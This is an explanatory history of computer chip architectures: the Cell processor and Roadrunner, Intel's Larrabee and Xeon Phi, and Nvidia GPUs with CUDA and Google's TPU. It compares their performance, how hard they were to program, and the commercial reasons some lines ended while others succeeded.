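IBM fixed the 64-bit weakness in 2008 with the PowerXCell 8i, which raised the 64-bit peak to about 102 billion operations per second. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, used 12,240 of these chips in a supercomputer called Roadrunner. IBM paired each PowerXCell with a core of an ordinary Opteron chip, but the SPEs supplied about 90% of the machine's peak speed.

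On 26 May 2008 Roadrunner became the first computer to pass one petaflop, or a million billion 64-bit operations per second, on Linpack, the standard test for ranking supercomputers. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier* reports a best run of 1.026 petaflops, or 74.5% of peak. That was more than twice the speed of the previous record holder. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009* notes that Roadrunner was also among the most energy-efficient machines on the list. Linpack consists largely of dense matrix multiplication, so it shows Cell at its best.

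By November 2008 Roadrunner was no longer the only petaflop machine. Jaguar, at another US government laboratory, had reached 1.059 petaflops, according to TOP500's *November 2008* (2008). *Trainblazing with roadrunner*, a journal article about the Los Alamos machine, describes Jaguar as "traditionally-architected".

### Games on the PlayStation 3

Game developers could use only six of the chip's eight SPEs. Sony disabled one in every console, which let it use chips with a manufacturing defect in one SPE, and reserved another for the operating system.

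Microsoft's competing console, the Xbox 360, used three modified copies of Cell's general core and no SPEs. A studio that wanted to sell a game on both consoles had to write SPE code that was useless on the Xbox, or leave most of the PlayStation 3's arithmetic capacity unused. Gabe Newell, the head of the game company Valve, complained in a 2007 interview with the magazine *Edge* that nothing a studio learned about the SPEs would apply to any other machine. Kazuo Hirai, who ran Sony's games business, defended the difficulty in 2009, arguing that developers would exhaust an easy console within a few years but would keep finding more speed in the PlayStation 3.

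### Why the line ended

Hirai's argument depended on developers having a reason to keep learning, and that reason weakened in late 2009, when IBM stopped work on a version of Cell with 32 SPEs. Sony chose a conventional x86 processor with a built-in GPU for the PlayStation 4 in 2013. SPE programs ran only on Cell, and the fastest ones depended on its exact instruction timings and the size of its local store. Without a successor, the month that a scientist spent learning the chip would be useful only until the machine wore out. CUDA, by contrast, let programmers run the same code on each new generation of Nvidia's GPUs.

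Low sales were the main problem for Itanium but not for Cell, since Sony sold tens of millions of consoles. But the PowerXCell 8i that scientists needed was a separate design, with a new memory interface and a larger chip, and it sold in far smaller numbers. Roadrunner, the best-known system built with it, used only about 12,000.

By 2009 Cell no longer had the highest 32-bit peak performance of any available processor. *Fast and small short vector SIMD matrix multiplication kernels* (Alvaro, Kurzak and Dongarra, 2008) had said that it did, but *Optimizing matrix multiplication for a short-vector SIMD architecture* (Kurzak, Alvaro and Dongarra, 2009) made an exception for GPUs. The exception may have been a correction rather than a response to new chips.

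Ordinary processors also improved faster than Cell's supporters expected. Williams and colleagues compared the twofold gain from putting two conventional cores on a chip with a potential 10- to 20-fold gain from a Cell with better 64-bit arithmetic. But conventional chips went beyond two cores, and in 2013 Los Alamos replaced Roadrunner with Cielo, a machine built from eight-core Opterons. Dividing each machine's Linpack speed by its number of chips gives about 62 billion operations per second per Opteron in Cielo and 84 billion per Cell in Roadrunner, so Cell had lost most of its advantage. The Opteron in the earlier tests peaked at only 4.4 billion. Cielo also cost about $54 million, against roughly $100 million for Roadrunner, although it was a few years newer and used about 70% more power.

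### The case that Cell was right about moving data

Cell's memory system did what its designers intended. On sparse matrices it was about seven times as fast as the Opteron and Itanium 2, although its main memory had only four times their bandwidth. Part of that gap arose because the Itanium 2 needed a storage format that wasted bandwidth on zeros. Cell's speed was also unusually easy to predict, because access times for the local store didn't depend on the contents of a cache. For the 64-bit heat computation, the prediction from Williams and colleagues' model was within 3% of the measured speed.

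Later AI chips brought back software-managed on-chip memory. Google's first TPU kept its data in it, and the start-up Groq built its chips around it. The reason for using it has also become stronger, because arithmetic has sped up more than main memory. To run at its peak, Cell had to do 32 operations for each number it fetched from main memory, while an H100 working with 16-bit numbers has to do about 590.

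Williams and colleagues pointed out that software-managed memory loses its advantage when a program's memory accesses are unpredictable. Games and many scientific programs have a lot of unpredictable accesses, but neural networks have few because their matrix sizes are usually fixed before the program runs. A compiler such as Google's XLA can therefore choose the tiles and schedule the transfers, which Cell programmers mostly had to do by hand.

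## Larrabee and Xeon Phi, 2006 to 2020: Intel's many-core alternative to the GPU

Cell's programmers had to move data by hand and write code that ran on no other chip. Intel tried to avoid both problems with Larrabee, a processor it began designing around 2006. Larrabee had many small cores that ran ordinary x86 code, each with an unusually wide unit for arithmetic on lists of numbers. Intel first meant to sell it as a graphics card, but cancelled that product in 2009 and turned the design into Xeon Phi, a line of supercomputer chips sold from 2012 to 2020.

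### Many small cores with wide vector units

Seiler, Carmean and colleagues (2008) argued in *Larrabee* that, for programs that split easily into parallel tasks, Intel could get more performance from the same chip area by using simpler cores. They noted that a new out-of-order processor that ran 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as its predecessor took two to three times the area on the same manufacturing process.

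The paper compares two designs that need about the same area and power. The first has two out-of-order cores, each able to work on four 32-bit numbers with one instruction. The second has ten in-order cores based on the Pentium of the early 1990s, each with a vector unit that works on 16 numbers at once. The second design can process 160 numbers per clock tick, compared with eight for the first. Its vector units can also multiply and add in a single instruction, which raises its advantage in peak speed from 20-fold to 40-fold. However, its peak rate for a single sequence of ordinary instructions is half that of the first design.

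Larrabee's cores had caches, and when one core changed a number, the hardware removed outdated copies from the others' caches, so programmers did not have to copy data in and out of local memory as they did on Cell. The vector unit could load 16 numbers from 16 different addresses, but the cache usually handled only one 64-byte block per clock cycle, so loading widely scattered data could take 16 cycles.

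Graphics cards have fixed circuits for steps such as working out which pixels a triangle covers. Larrabee did most of these steps in software, so that programmers could change them. Intel kept dedicated circuits for texture filtering, which blends the colours of surface images, because software would have taken 12 to 40 times as long.

### The cancelled graphics card

Intel planned to launch the Larrabee graphics card in 2009 or 2010. According to *Intel Shelves Larrabee as a GPU Project* (2009), Intel showed it running at one trillion operations per second in November 2009. AMD was already selling a graphics card with a peak of 2.7 trillion. Intel cancelled Larrabee as a product in December, and a spokesman said both the chip and its software were behind schedule. Channel Insider's *Intel Bails on Larrabee Graphics Chip*, a Reuters report, adds that Intel expected the delays to make the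 card uncompetitive. Because Intel never sold the card, there is little evidence on whether software could have replaced the fixed graphics circuits at a competitive speed.

AnandTech's *Intel kills Larrabee GPU* (May 2010) reported that Intel had ruled out a separate graphics product, at least in the short term, and would aim the design at scientific computing. The article put the potential market for GPUs in five fields, including seismic surveys and finance, at about $1.1 billion.

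### Knights Corner and Knights Landing

Knights Corner, the first commercial chip in the new line, went on sale in November 2012 under the name Xeon Phi. It came on a card that plugged into a server beside ordinary Xeon processors. Knights Landing followed in June 2016 and could be a server's main processor, which removed the slow link between the card and the rest of the machine. It also had up to 16 gigabytes of fast memory in the same package, with five to six times the bandwidth of the server's ordinary memory.

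The table includes Knights Mill, a 2017 version of Xeon Phi for deep learning. The Knights Corner figures come from *An Empirical Study of Intel Xeon Phi* (Fang, Varbanescu and colleagues, 2013), and the others from *Double-precision FPUs in High-Performance Computing* (Domke, Matsumura and colleagues, 2018). Fang's group measured bandwidth for reading only, while Domke's group measured it for a mix of reading and writing.

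| Chip (model) | Cores | 512-bit vector units per core | Fast memory (GB) | Measured bandwidth (billion bytes/s) | 64-bit peak (trillion operations/s) | 32-bit peak (trillion operations/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights Corner (5110P) | 60 | 1 | 8 | 164 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Knights Landing (7210F) | 64 | 2 | 16 | 439 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Knights Mill (7295) | 72 | 1, plus 2 low-precision units | 16 | 430 | 1.7 | 13.8 |

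Knights Corner's measured bandwidth was only about half the advertised 320 GB/s. Even so, China's Tianhe-2, which combined Knights Corner cards with ordinary Xeons, ranked as the world's fastest supercomputer from June 2013 until late 2015.

### Why existing code ran slowly

Intel's main selling point was that programmers could keep their usual languages and tools. Knights Corner did not support the older vector instructions in existing Xeon programs, so users generally had to recompile those programs. Knights Landing supported those instructions, according to *MILC staggered conjugate gradient performance on Intel KNL* (2016). But neither recompiling a program nor running it unchanged ensured that it used the wide vector units well.

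Fang and colleagues reached Knights Corner's full 64-bit peak of 1,008 billion operations per second, but only with a test loop written for the purpose. The loop filled every position in the vector units, paired each multiplication with an addition, and ran several threads (parallel streams of instructions) on every core. Handling one 64-bit number at a time cut the maximum speed to an eighth. Multiplying without paired additions halved it again. Running one thread per core at least halved it once more, because a core could not start instructions from the same thread on consecutive clock ticks. A program with all three faults could reach at most 31.5 billion operations per second, or 3% of the peak.

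Existing programs often had the first fault, because compilers have to be cautious. Take a loop that updates a list x using a list y:

```
for each i:  x[i] = x[i] + s * y[i]
```

A compiler can safely handle 16 values of i with one instruction if the two lists occupy separate parts of memory. But if y[i] is stored in the same place as x[i−1], each step needs the result of the step before, and doing 16 at once gives wrong answers. When the compiler cannot rule this out, it may handle one number at a time. Teodoro, Kurc and colleagues (2013), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of Intel Xeon Phi, GPU, and CPU*, found that Intel's compiler did not use the vector unit for some loops with complicated memory addresses, and they had to add directives telling it to do so.

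The small cores were slow at everything else. In *Hierarchical Parallelisation of Functional Renormalisation Group Calculations* (2015), a physics program that did not use the vector unit took about nine times as long on one Knights Corner core as on an ordinary one. If a tenth of a program's time on one ordinary core goes to work that can't be split among cores, then at that ratio this work alone would take 90% as long on Knights Corner as the whole program took on the ordinary core.

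### Recompiled code against tuned code

Domke and colleagues recompiled about 20 scientific test programs, without tuning them by hand, for Knights Landing and for a server with two 12-core Xeons. Knights Landing had 3.9 times the server's peak 64-bit speed and 3.6 times its memory bandwidth. By the roofline formula, a 64-bit program limited by either should have run more than three times as fast. Yet 10 of the 17 programs that mostly compute and have comparable timings ran slower on Knights Landing. A genetics program took nearly eight times as long, and the largest speedup was about twofold. Most of the programs that ran faster were limited by memory bandwidth, so their speedups came more from the fast memory than from the vector units.

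Intel's tuned version of Linpack reached 48% of peak on Knights Landing, compared with 97% on the Xeons. No other program tested got above 10.5% of peak on Knights Landing.

These tests fairly measure recompiled code, but the chip could run programs faster after more work on the code. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), a US government facility, installed over 9,300 Knights Landing chips in its Cori supercomputer. NERSC staff, Intel and the computer maker Cray helped 20 teams of scientists prepare their programs. *Evaluating and Optimizing the NERSC Workload on Knights Landing* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2016) describes the work on Quantum ESPRESSO, which simulates materials. At first its main calculation took 1.6 times as long on Knights Landing as on a server with two 16-core Xeons. The team reorganised the loops to give each thread more work between pauses,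 grouped many Fourier transforms into each library call, and placed the most-used data in the fast memory. The calculation then ran 2.9 times as fast as before, and 1.8 times as fast as on the Xeons.

Small coding choices had large effects on speed. Adding a standard instruction that makes the compiler treat two nested loops as one nearly halved the speed, because the compiler could no longer determine that the numbers lay side by side in memory.

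Even after tuning, some programs ran faster on Xeons than on Knights Landing. Nyx, a cosmology program, became about twice as fast but still ran 40% faster on the Xeon server. Knights Landing moved nearly five times as much data from memory, and the researchers suspect that it was slower partly because it lacked the Xeons' large shared cache. One part of a climate model became 1.9 times faster on Knights Landing, but the same changes made it 1.75 times faster on the Xeons, which stayed ahead. Because both chips ran the same code, work done for Xeon Phi often sped up programs on the ordinary processors it competed with. NERSC supported more than 600 applications, so most of its users did not get this kind of help with tuning.

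Moving to a newer chip could speed up a program without any changes to its code. In *Co-design of a particle-in-cell plasma simulation code for Intel Xeon Phi* (2016), a plasma program already tuned for Knights Corner ran 2.43 times as fast on Knights Landing after being recompiled. Further optimization sped it up by another factor of 1.89. It then ran 2.35 times as fast as on a 14-core Xeon, but reached only 100 billion operations per second, less than 4% of Knights Landing's peak.

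### Comparisons with GPUs

Code that wasn't carefully tuned ran much slower on Xeon Phi than on GPUs. In *Performance of Kepler GTX Titan GPUs and Xeon Phi System* (2013), a program for solving large sets of equations ran about ten times slower on Knights Corner than on Nvidia's GTX Titan, and about five times slower than on the GTX 480, a card from 2010, even though Intel's compiler had vectorised it. *Code Optimization on Kepler GPUs and Xeon Phi* (2014) reports that a solver without proper vectorisation ran on Xeon Phi at a sixteenth of the speed of a GTX Titan Black.

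Hand-tuning closed most of this gap on suitable programs. *Evaluation of the Intel Xeon Phi 7120 and NVIDIA K80 as accelerators* (2015) found one of the two GPUs on a K80 card 15 to 20% faster than a Xeon Phi 7120, which ran nearly the same code as the optimised version for ordinary processors. In analysing microscope images of tissue, Teodoro and colleagues found Knights Corner level with a GPU or slightly ahead on tasks that read data in a regular order, but the GPU was much better at tasks that jumped around in memory. In some of those tasks, several threads might change the same number. Knights Corner had no vector instructions for doing that safely, so its vector units went unused.

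Xeon Phi was easier to program in some ways. For one task, Teodoro's group could use a standard C++ queue, whereas on the GPU they had needed to design a complicated one themselves. But *Splotch* (2016), which describes a program that draws images from astronomical data, concluded that making the program run efficiently took about as much time and effort on Xeon Phi as on a GPU, although the core algorithms needed fewer changes. The GPU version was still faster, though only slightly in some areas. A laboratory that had to do this much work anyway had less reason to avoid Nvidia's CUDA.

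### Knights Mill and deep learning

Neural networks suited the design better, because their regular matrix arithmetic fills vector units easily. *Benchmarking Data Analysis and Machine Learning Applications on the Intel KNL* (2017) found that Caffe, a deep-learning program, ran 2.7 times as fast on Knights Landing as on an older Xeon. But Nvidia's Pascal GPU, from the same year as Knights Landing, could perform at most 10.6 trillion 32-bit operations per second, compared with 6 trillion for Intel's chip, according to *Machines and Algorithms* (2017).

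Intel released Knights Mill in December 2017. In each core, it replaced one of the two general vector units with two units for low-precision arithmetic, which raised peak 32-bit speed 2.6-fold and cut peak 64-bit speed by a third. The gain was much smaller on an actual network. Domke and colleagues timed CANDLE, a deep-learning program for cancer research, at 50.5 seconds on Knights Mill, 59.8 on Knights Landing and 78.2 on the two Xeons. Knights Mill drew little power during the test, so they suspected that Intel's software library was not using the whole chip.

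Using 16-bit numbers should have doubled the speed again. *Anatomy Of High-Performance Deep Learning Convolutions On SIMD Architectures* (2018) reported that the change made the two main steps of training an image-recognition network only about 1.6 times faster and weight updates 1.3 times faster. The gains fell short partly because the chip still produced its results in 32 bits. Even a full doubling would have meant about 28 trillion operations per second, about a quarter of the 16-bit peak of the matrix units in Nvidia's V100, also from 2017. Intel had meanwhile begun buying companies that designed chips specifically for neural networks.

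### The Aurora supercomputer

In April 2015 the US Department of Energy ordered a supercomputer called Aurora for Argonne National Laboratory, in a deal worth about $200 million with Intel as the main contractor. Aurora was due in 2018, with Knights Hill chips, the successors to Knights Landing, and a peak of about 180 petaflops. Argonne also installed Theta, a smaller machine that used Knights Landing, partly so that scientists could prepare their programs for Aurora.

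Knights Hill depended on Intel's 10-nanometre manufacturing process, which was running years late. In 2017 Intel cancelled the chip, and the department changed its order to a machine of at least 1,000 petaflops, due in 2021, with a new Intel GPU. The GPU was also late, and Intel didn't finish installing Aurora's processors until June 2023. The machine passed 1,000 petaflops on the Linpack test in May 2024. Scientists who had prepared for a processor with many x86 cores had to adapt their programs to GPUs.

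A 2015 forecast of US computing capacity based on signed contracts would have included 180 petaflops from the Aurora supercomputer at Argonne, starting in 2018. Because Intel cancelled the chip planned for Aurora, the machine supplied nothing for the first five years after that date, and then more than five times the planned amount. The forecast would have been too high at first and too low later.

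The department had partly protected itself against this by requiring Argonne and Oak Ridge National Laboratory to choose different designs under the same purchasing programme. Oak Ridge chose IBM processors with Nvidia GPUs, and its machine, Summit, became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2018.

Tianhe-2's Chinese operators also lost their source of chips, in their case because in 2015 the United States refused Intel permission to supply more processors for an upgrade. They later replaced the Xeon Phi cards with accelerators designed in China.

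### The end of the line

Intel announced the end of Knights Landing in 2018 and of Knights Mill in 2019. Its manufacturing trouble was part of the reason, because a working Knights Hill would have given existing customers a faster chip to move to. But demand for Xeon Phi was also weak. When Intel had to choose a new design for Aurora, it chose a GPU over a later Xeon Phi, which suggests it no longer expected many small x86 cores to compete.

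From 2017 Intel built AVX-512, the 512-bit vector instructions that Knights Landing had introduced, into its ordinary Xeon processors. Those chips have large out-of-order cores, so code that does not use the vector units still runs quickly. The Xeons that Intel supplied for Aurora also brought back fast memory in the processor package. Programmers who had spent months reorganising their loops for Xeon Phi could therefore reuse much of that work on ordinary servers, whereas Cell's programmers could not do this with code written for its SPEs.

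## GPUs and Google's TPU, 2006 to 2017: two new architectures that succeeded

In November 2006, the month the PlayStation 3 went on sale, Nvidia released the GeForce 8800, a graphics card for PC games that could also run general programs. In 2015, Google began installing the first TPU, a chip that did little except multiply matrices, in its data centres. Like Cell, both were new architectures that needed new software, but both lines are still in production, and together they now do most AI work.

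### Hiding memory delays with threads

A graphics card runs a small program for every corner of every triangle in a scene and for every pixel on the screen. A 1,600 by 1,200 screen has 1.92 million pixels, and the card can compute their colours in almost any order. Players don't notice how long one pixel takes, as long as the whole frame is ready in about a thirtieth of a second.

Older graphics cards had separate processors for the corners of triangles and for pixels. *NVIDIA Tesla* (Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues, 2008), written by engineers of the GeForce 8800, explains that one kind often sat idle, the corner processors when triangles were large and the pixel processors when they were small. Nvidia therefore replaced both with a single kind of processor that could run either program, which made it general enough for work unrelated to graphics.

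The GeForce 8800 had 128 simple cores in 16 groups of eight. Each group kept up to 768 threads in progress, in 24 batches of 32 called warps. All the threads in a warp ran the same instruction, which took the eight cores four clock cycles to execute for all 32 threads. Every thread had its own registers, so the group could switch to another warp without losing any time.

Suppose a load from main memory takes 400 ticks. The warp that issued the load waits while the group runs the other 23 warps. Each instruction keeps the group busy for four ticks, so those warps cover the whole delay if each has about five instructions ready. On Itanium, the compiler had to find hundreds of unrelated instructions inside one program to cover a delay like that. A GPU takes them from other threads, which the programmer has already declared independent.

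This makes each thread very slow. In a full group, a thread gets one instruction every 96 ticks, so the design only suits programs that can keep thousands of threads busy. Running more threads also doesn't increase the chip's memory bandwidth, so the roofline limit still applies. But graphics needs a lot of bandwidth, and the GeForce 8800 had about 96 billion bytes per second, nearly four times as much as Cell. Lindholm and colleagues put the peak of the fastest model's main arithmetic units at 384 billion 32-bit operations per second, so a program needed four operations per byte to keep them busy, compared with eight on Cell.

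If the threads in a warp take different sides of a branch, the warp runs the two sides one after the other, switching off the threads that didn't take the side being run. This resembles Itanium's predication, but the chip does it only when the threads diverge.

### CUDA

Researchers were already using graphics cards for non-graphics calculations, but they had to present their data as images and their programs as code for colouring pixels. At Stanford, Ian Buck wrote Brook, a programming system that hid some of this. He then joined Nvidia, where he managed its software for general computing. Nvidia announced CUDA and a compiler for the C language on 8 November 2006 (NVIDIA, 2006).

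CUDA adds a few features to C. The loop that caused trouble for Xeon Phi's compiler, which adds a multiple of one list to another, looks like this for a million elements:

```
__global__ void update(int n, float s, float *x, float *y)
{
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;  // this thread's element
    if (i < n)  x[i] = x[i] + s * y[i];
}

update<<<3907, 256>>>(1000000, s, x, y);            // start the threads
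```

The CUDA version has no loop. Its last line starts 3,907 blocks of 256 threads, one thread for each element, and the test stops the 192 extra threads. On Xeon Phi, the compiler had to prove that the elements were independent before it could use the vector unit. In CUDA, the programmer asserts that they are by starting a separate thread for each element. If the programmer is wrong, the program may give wrong answers, but the compiler never has to fall back to processing one number at a time.

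Blocks have to work whatever order they run in, so a GPU can spread them over as many groups of cores as it has. *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (Nickolls, Buck and colleagues, 2008) points out that the same compiled program therefore runs on small and large GPUs. According to Nvidia's slides on the next generation, which had 240 cores instead of 128, customers' C code ran up to twice as fast without changes. Nvidia could also redesign its hardware freely, because the CUDA compiler translates a program into an intermediate language called PTX, and Nvidia's own software turns that into instructions for a particular GPU.

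GPUs also had hand-managed on-chip memory, 16 kilobytes for each group of cores, but programmers could get a program running without it. Nickolls and colleagues wrote a program to multiply a sparse matrix by a vector that looked almost the same as the ordinary C version. Using the hand-managed memory to hold parts of the vector made the program about 20% faster. On Cell, programmers had to write the data transfers before such a program could run.

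The same article reports early scientific programs that ran 10 to 263 times as fast on a GPU as on an ordinary processor. Such figures overstate the GPU's advantage because the ordinary processor was running serial code. For example, a molecular simulation on a 2010 Nvidia GPU ran 144 times as fast as on one core of a server, but only 17 times as fast as on all eight cores. That was still a large gain for the price of a graphics card, and by Nvidia's count CUDA had tens of thousands of developers within a year of its release.

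### How games paid for the design

The Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006) reported that the GeForce 8800 would sell for $599 or $449 and that its first buyers would be "hardcore gamers". Nvidia put CUDA into all its later gaming cards too, although few gamers had any use for it. Zuhair's *NVIDIA CEO Reveals How The Company Survived an “Existential Threat”* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, recalled in 2026 that this raised the company's costs by 50% when its gross margin was 35%. If that figure is literally correct, costs would have risen from 65% to 97.5% of the price, leaving almost nothing for research or salaries.

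Huang was speaking some twenty years later, and his numbers may be imprecise. But the company had a difficult period, and its graphics business sustained it. Nvidia's annual report shows a loss of $68 million in fiscal 2010, then a profit of $253 million on revenue of $3.54 billion in fiscal 2011, before there was significant demand from AI. By 2010 Nvidia had shipped almost 220 million GPUs that could run CUDA. A billion dollars of design work spread over that many chips comes to less than $5 each.

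### AlexNet

In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto, now known as AlexNet, won with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe training a network with 60 million parameters on 1.2 million images. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580s, gaming cards with three gigabytes of memory each. The network was too big for one card, so they put half of its artificial neurons on each and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. The winning entry averaged several such networks, so it needed more than one training run.

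Most of the layers were convolutions, which apply the same small grids of weights at every position in an image. Each position is a separate calculation, much like a pixel in a game. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote their own CUDA code for this and published it. They also said their results would improve if they simply waited for faster GPUs and larger datasets, which gave other researchers a good reason to buy GPUs.

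Most of those researchers did not have to learn CUDA. *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017) lists five software frameworks, including TensorFlow and PyTorch, that ran neural networks on specialised hardware. It adds that researchers could by then rent large numbers of GPUs for a few thousand dollars.

### Google's reason to build a chip

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google came to design its own chip. Google's engineers had discussed special chips since 2006, but few programs would have used them, and those few could run almost for free on spare servers. In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech-recognition neural networks would require it to double its data centres. It bought GPUs for training and began designing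 a chip for inference, aiming for ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU.

Google designed, built and installed the TPU in 15 months, whereas Itanium took seven years from its announcement to its launch. The team saved time by leaving out caches, branch prediction and out-of-order execution, and the control circuits took up only 2% of the chip. The TPU came on a card that fitted into existing servers, which sent it only about a dozen kinds of instructions. It worked mainly on 8-bit whole numbers, which are usually accurate enough for inference. Multiplying two of them can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication.

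### A systolic array, step by step

The main part of the TPU is a grid of 65,536 cells, 256 on a side, each of which can do one multiplication and one addition per clock tick. Engineers call this design a systolic array, because data moves through it in regular pulses, like blood pumped by a heart. A grid of three by three cells is enough to show how it works. Suppose it has to multiply the data matrix A by the weight matrix W:

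```
      1 2 3         2 1 3               13  8 11
A  =  4 5 6    W =  1 2 1     A × W  =  31 20 29
      7 8 9         3 1 2               49 32 47
```

The grid first loads one weight into each cell, so the top row holds 2, 1, 3. The weights then stay in place while data enters from the left. On every tick, the data moves one cell to the right, and each cell multiplies the number arriving from the left by its weight, adds the total arriving from above, and passes the new total to the cell below.

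1. On tick 1, the number 1 enters the top-left cell, which holds the weight 2. The cell sends 1 × 2 = 2 down and the number 1 to the right.
2. On tick 2, the number 2 enters the left cell of the middle row, which holds the weight 1. It computes 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 and sends this down. At the same time, the top-middle cell uses the number 1 again, to begin the second total.
3. On tick 3, the number 3 enters the bottom-left cell, which holds the weight 3. It computes 4 + 3 × 3 = 13, the first entry of the answer.

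Each row of the grid starts one tick after the row above it, so that its data meets the right totals. The rest of the calculation follows the same pattern:

| Tick | Enters top row | Enters middle row | Enters bottom row | Answers that come out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | – | – |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| 4 | – | 8 | 6 | 31, 8 |
| 5 | – | – | 9 | 49, 20, 11 |
| 6 | – | – | – | 32, 29 |
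| 7 | – | – | – | 47 |

The grid reads each number in A from on-chip memory once and uses it three times. The TPU uses each number it reads this way in 256 multiplications. This saves a lot of power, because reading a large on-chip memory uses much more energy than the arithmetic. In the small example, many cells are idle at the start and end, when data has not reached them or has already passed. With a long stream of data, every cell works on nearly every tick.

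Changing the weights took the TPU 256 clock cycles, so each arithmetic unit could load its next weight while using the current one. Programmers of the Cell processor did the same by hand with spare buffers. Like the Cell's local memory, the TPU's 28 megabytes of on-chip memory had no automatic caching, but Google's software managed the transfers, so the people who wrote the neural networks did not have to.

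At 700 million ticks per second, the 65,536 cells peak at 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

### Speed on Google's own programs

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with Intel's 18-core Haswell server processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU, both of which Google was using in the same data centres. They tested six neural networks that together represented 95% of the inference work. Two were MLPs, in which every neuron connects to every neuron of the layer before. Two were LSTMs, which process sequences such as sentences to translate, and two were CNNs, which are convolutional networks like AlexNet.

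| Network | Share of TPU use, July 2016 | Multiply-adds per byte of weights read | Share of the TPU's peak reached | Speed compared with Haswell | Speed compared with K80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 61% (both MLPs) | 200 | 13% | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| MLP1 | | 168 | 11% | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| LSTM0 | 29% (both LSTMs) | 64 | 4% | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| LSTM1 | | 96 | 3% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| CNN0 | 5% (both CNNs) | 2,888 | 93% | 40.3 | 25.4 |
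| CNN1 | | 1,750 | 15% | 71.0 | 26.3 |

On average, weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as Haswell and 15 times as fast as the K80, which is the source of the well-known figure of "15 to 30 times". If all six networks count equally, the averages are 14.5 and 13.2.

The MLPs and LSTMs, which made up 90% of the work, could not get weights from memory fast enough. The TPU's main memory supplied only 34 billion bytes per second, about a fifth as much as the K80's. By the roofline formula, a program needed to do about 1,350 multiply-adds per byte of weights to reach the TPU's peak, and the four MLPs and LSTMs did between 64 and 200. CNN1 did enough, but it still reached only 15% of peak, partly because some of its layers were too narrow to fill the grid.

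In 2014 some Google engineers expected the TPU to handle requests in batches large enough to reach its peak speed, because one early use was processing images offline. Then developers of many interactive services wanted to use the chip, and they set strict limits on response time. For the network MLP0 the limit was 7 milliseconds, which allowed batches of about 200 requests on the TPU but only 16 on the K80. Without the limit, the best rates were 280,000 requests per second for the TPU and 36,465 for the K80, so the TPU was about 8 times as fast instead of 17.

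The engineers also estimated that the K80's type of memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's average speed, while adding about 10% to the chip's area and 10 watts to its power use. A larger grid of 512 by 512 cells would have made the TPU slightly slower. For example, one network used matrices 600 numbers wide, which the existing grid covered in nine steps taking 18 microseconds in total. The larger grid would have needed only four steps, but each would have taken four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds.

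All these results come from Google engineers, who picked the rival chips and had reason to favour their own. They ran the K80 without its faster clock mode, which would have sped up LSTM1 by 40%. All the Haswell results use floating-point arithmetic, although 8-bit arithmetic had made the one network they tried it on about 3.5 times as fast. A newer Nvidia GPU, the P40, could do at most 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half the TPU's peak, but it was not available in early 2015. These choices are not enough to explain a 15-fold gap, though the gap would have been much smaller against the P40.

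Knights Landing and the TPU both ran most programs at about a tenth of their peak speed or less. The TPU was still fast because its arithmetic took so little power that it could have about 26 times as many multiply-add units as the K80 and use less than half the power in total. At 13% of its peak it did over 12 trillion operations per second, while the K80 could do at most 2.8 trillion, though at higher precision.

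### What Itanium, Cell and Xeon Phi lacked

The table compares the five chips by who paid for the early generations, how well the main workload fitted, and who controlled the software.

| Chip | Early buyers | Main workload | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itanium | Mostly HP's existing customers | Business programs with unpredictable loads and branches | Mostly belonged to other companies, with little reason to adapt it |
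| Cell | PlayStation 3 owners | Games and, later, scientific programs | Studios and scientists wrote it for one chip |
| Xeon Phi | Mainly research laboratories | Existing scientific programs that rarely filled the vector units | Intel supplied the compilers, and users had to tune their own programs |
| Nvidia GPUs | Gamers | Graphics, then neural networks | Nvidia controlled CUDA and kept old programs working on new chips |
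| TPU | Google | Google's own neural networks | Google controlled the framework, the compiler and the applications |

A paying market alone did not make an architecture succeed. Cell had tens of millions of buyers, and HP's customers kept Itanium in production for two decades. But PlayStation owners would buy a new console whatever processor was inside it, so Sony had no need to make another Cell. PC gamers, by contrast, replaced their graphics cards every few years to get faster ones. Their purchases paid for each new GPU generation, and CUDA programs also benefited from the faster chips.

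Demand for neural networks was also growing quickly, whereas Itanium's customers could move to x86 servers and laboratories using Xeon Phi could buy GPUs. Google also had the advantage of being its own customer. It did not have to persuade anyone to rewrite software, because its networks were TensorFlow programs of 100 to 1,500 lines that could run on GPUs or TPUs.

Five cases can't show which of these advantages mattered most, and the two successful chips had all of them.

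### Was the GPU's success luck?

Nvidia did not design CUDA for neural networks. When it released a public test version in February 2007, it named oil and gas exploration, bioscience and financial modelling as suitable uses, and did not mention AI (NVIDIA, 2007). It could not have planned for Krizhevsky and colleagues, a Toronto research group, to win an image-recognition contest with two gaming cards five years later. The group wrote that GPUs were "luckily" powerful enough by then to train large neural networks.

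But the match between GPUs and neural networks was less accidental than the timing. In 2008, Lindholm and colleagues wrote that their chip suited work with thousands of independent calculations, a lot of floating-point arithmetic, heavy memory traffic and little communication between threads, where the total amount of work done mattered more than the delay for any one result. Training a neural network fits nearly all of this description. Nvidia had built the chip for a broad class of problems, one of which became very valuable.

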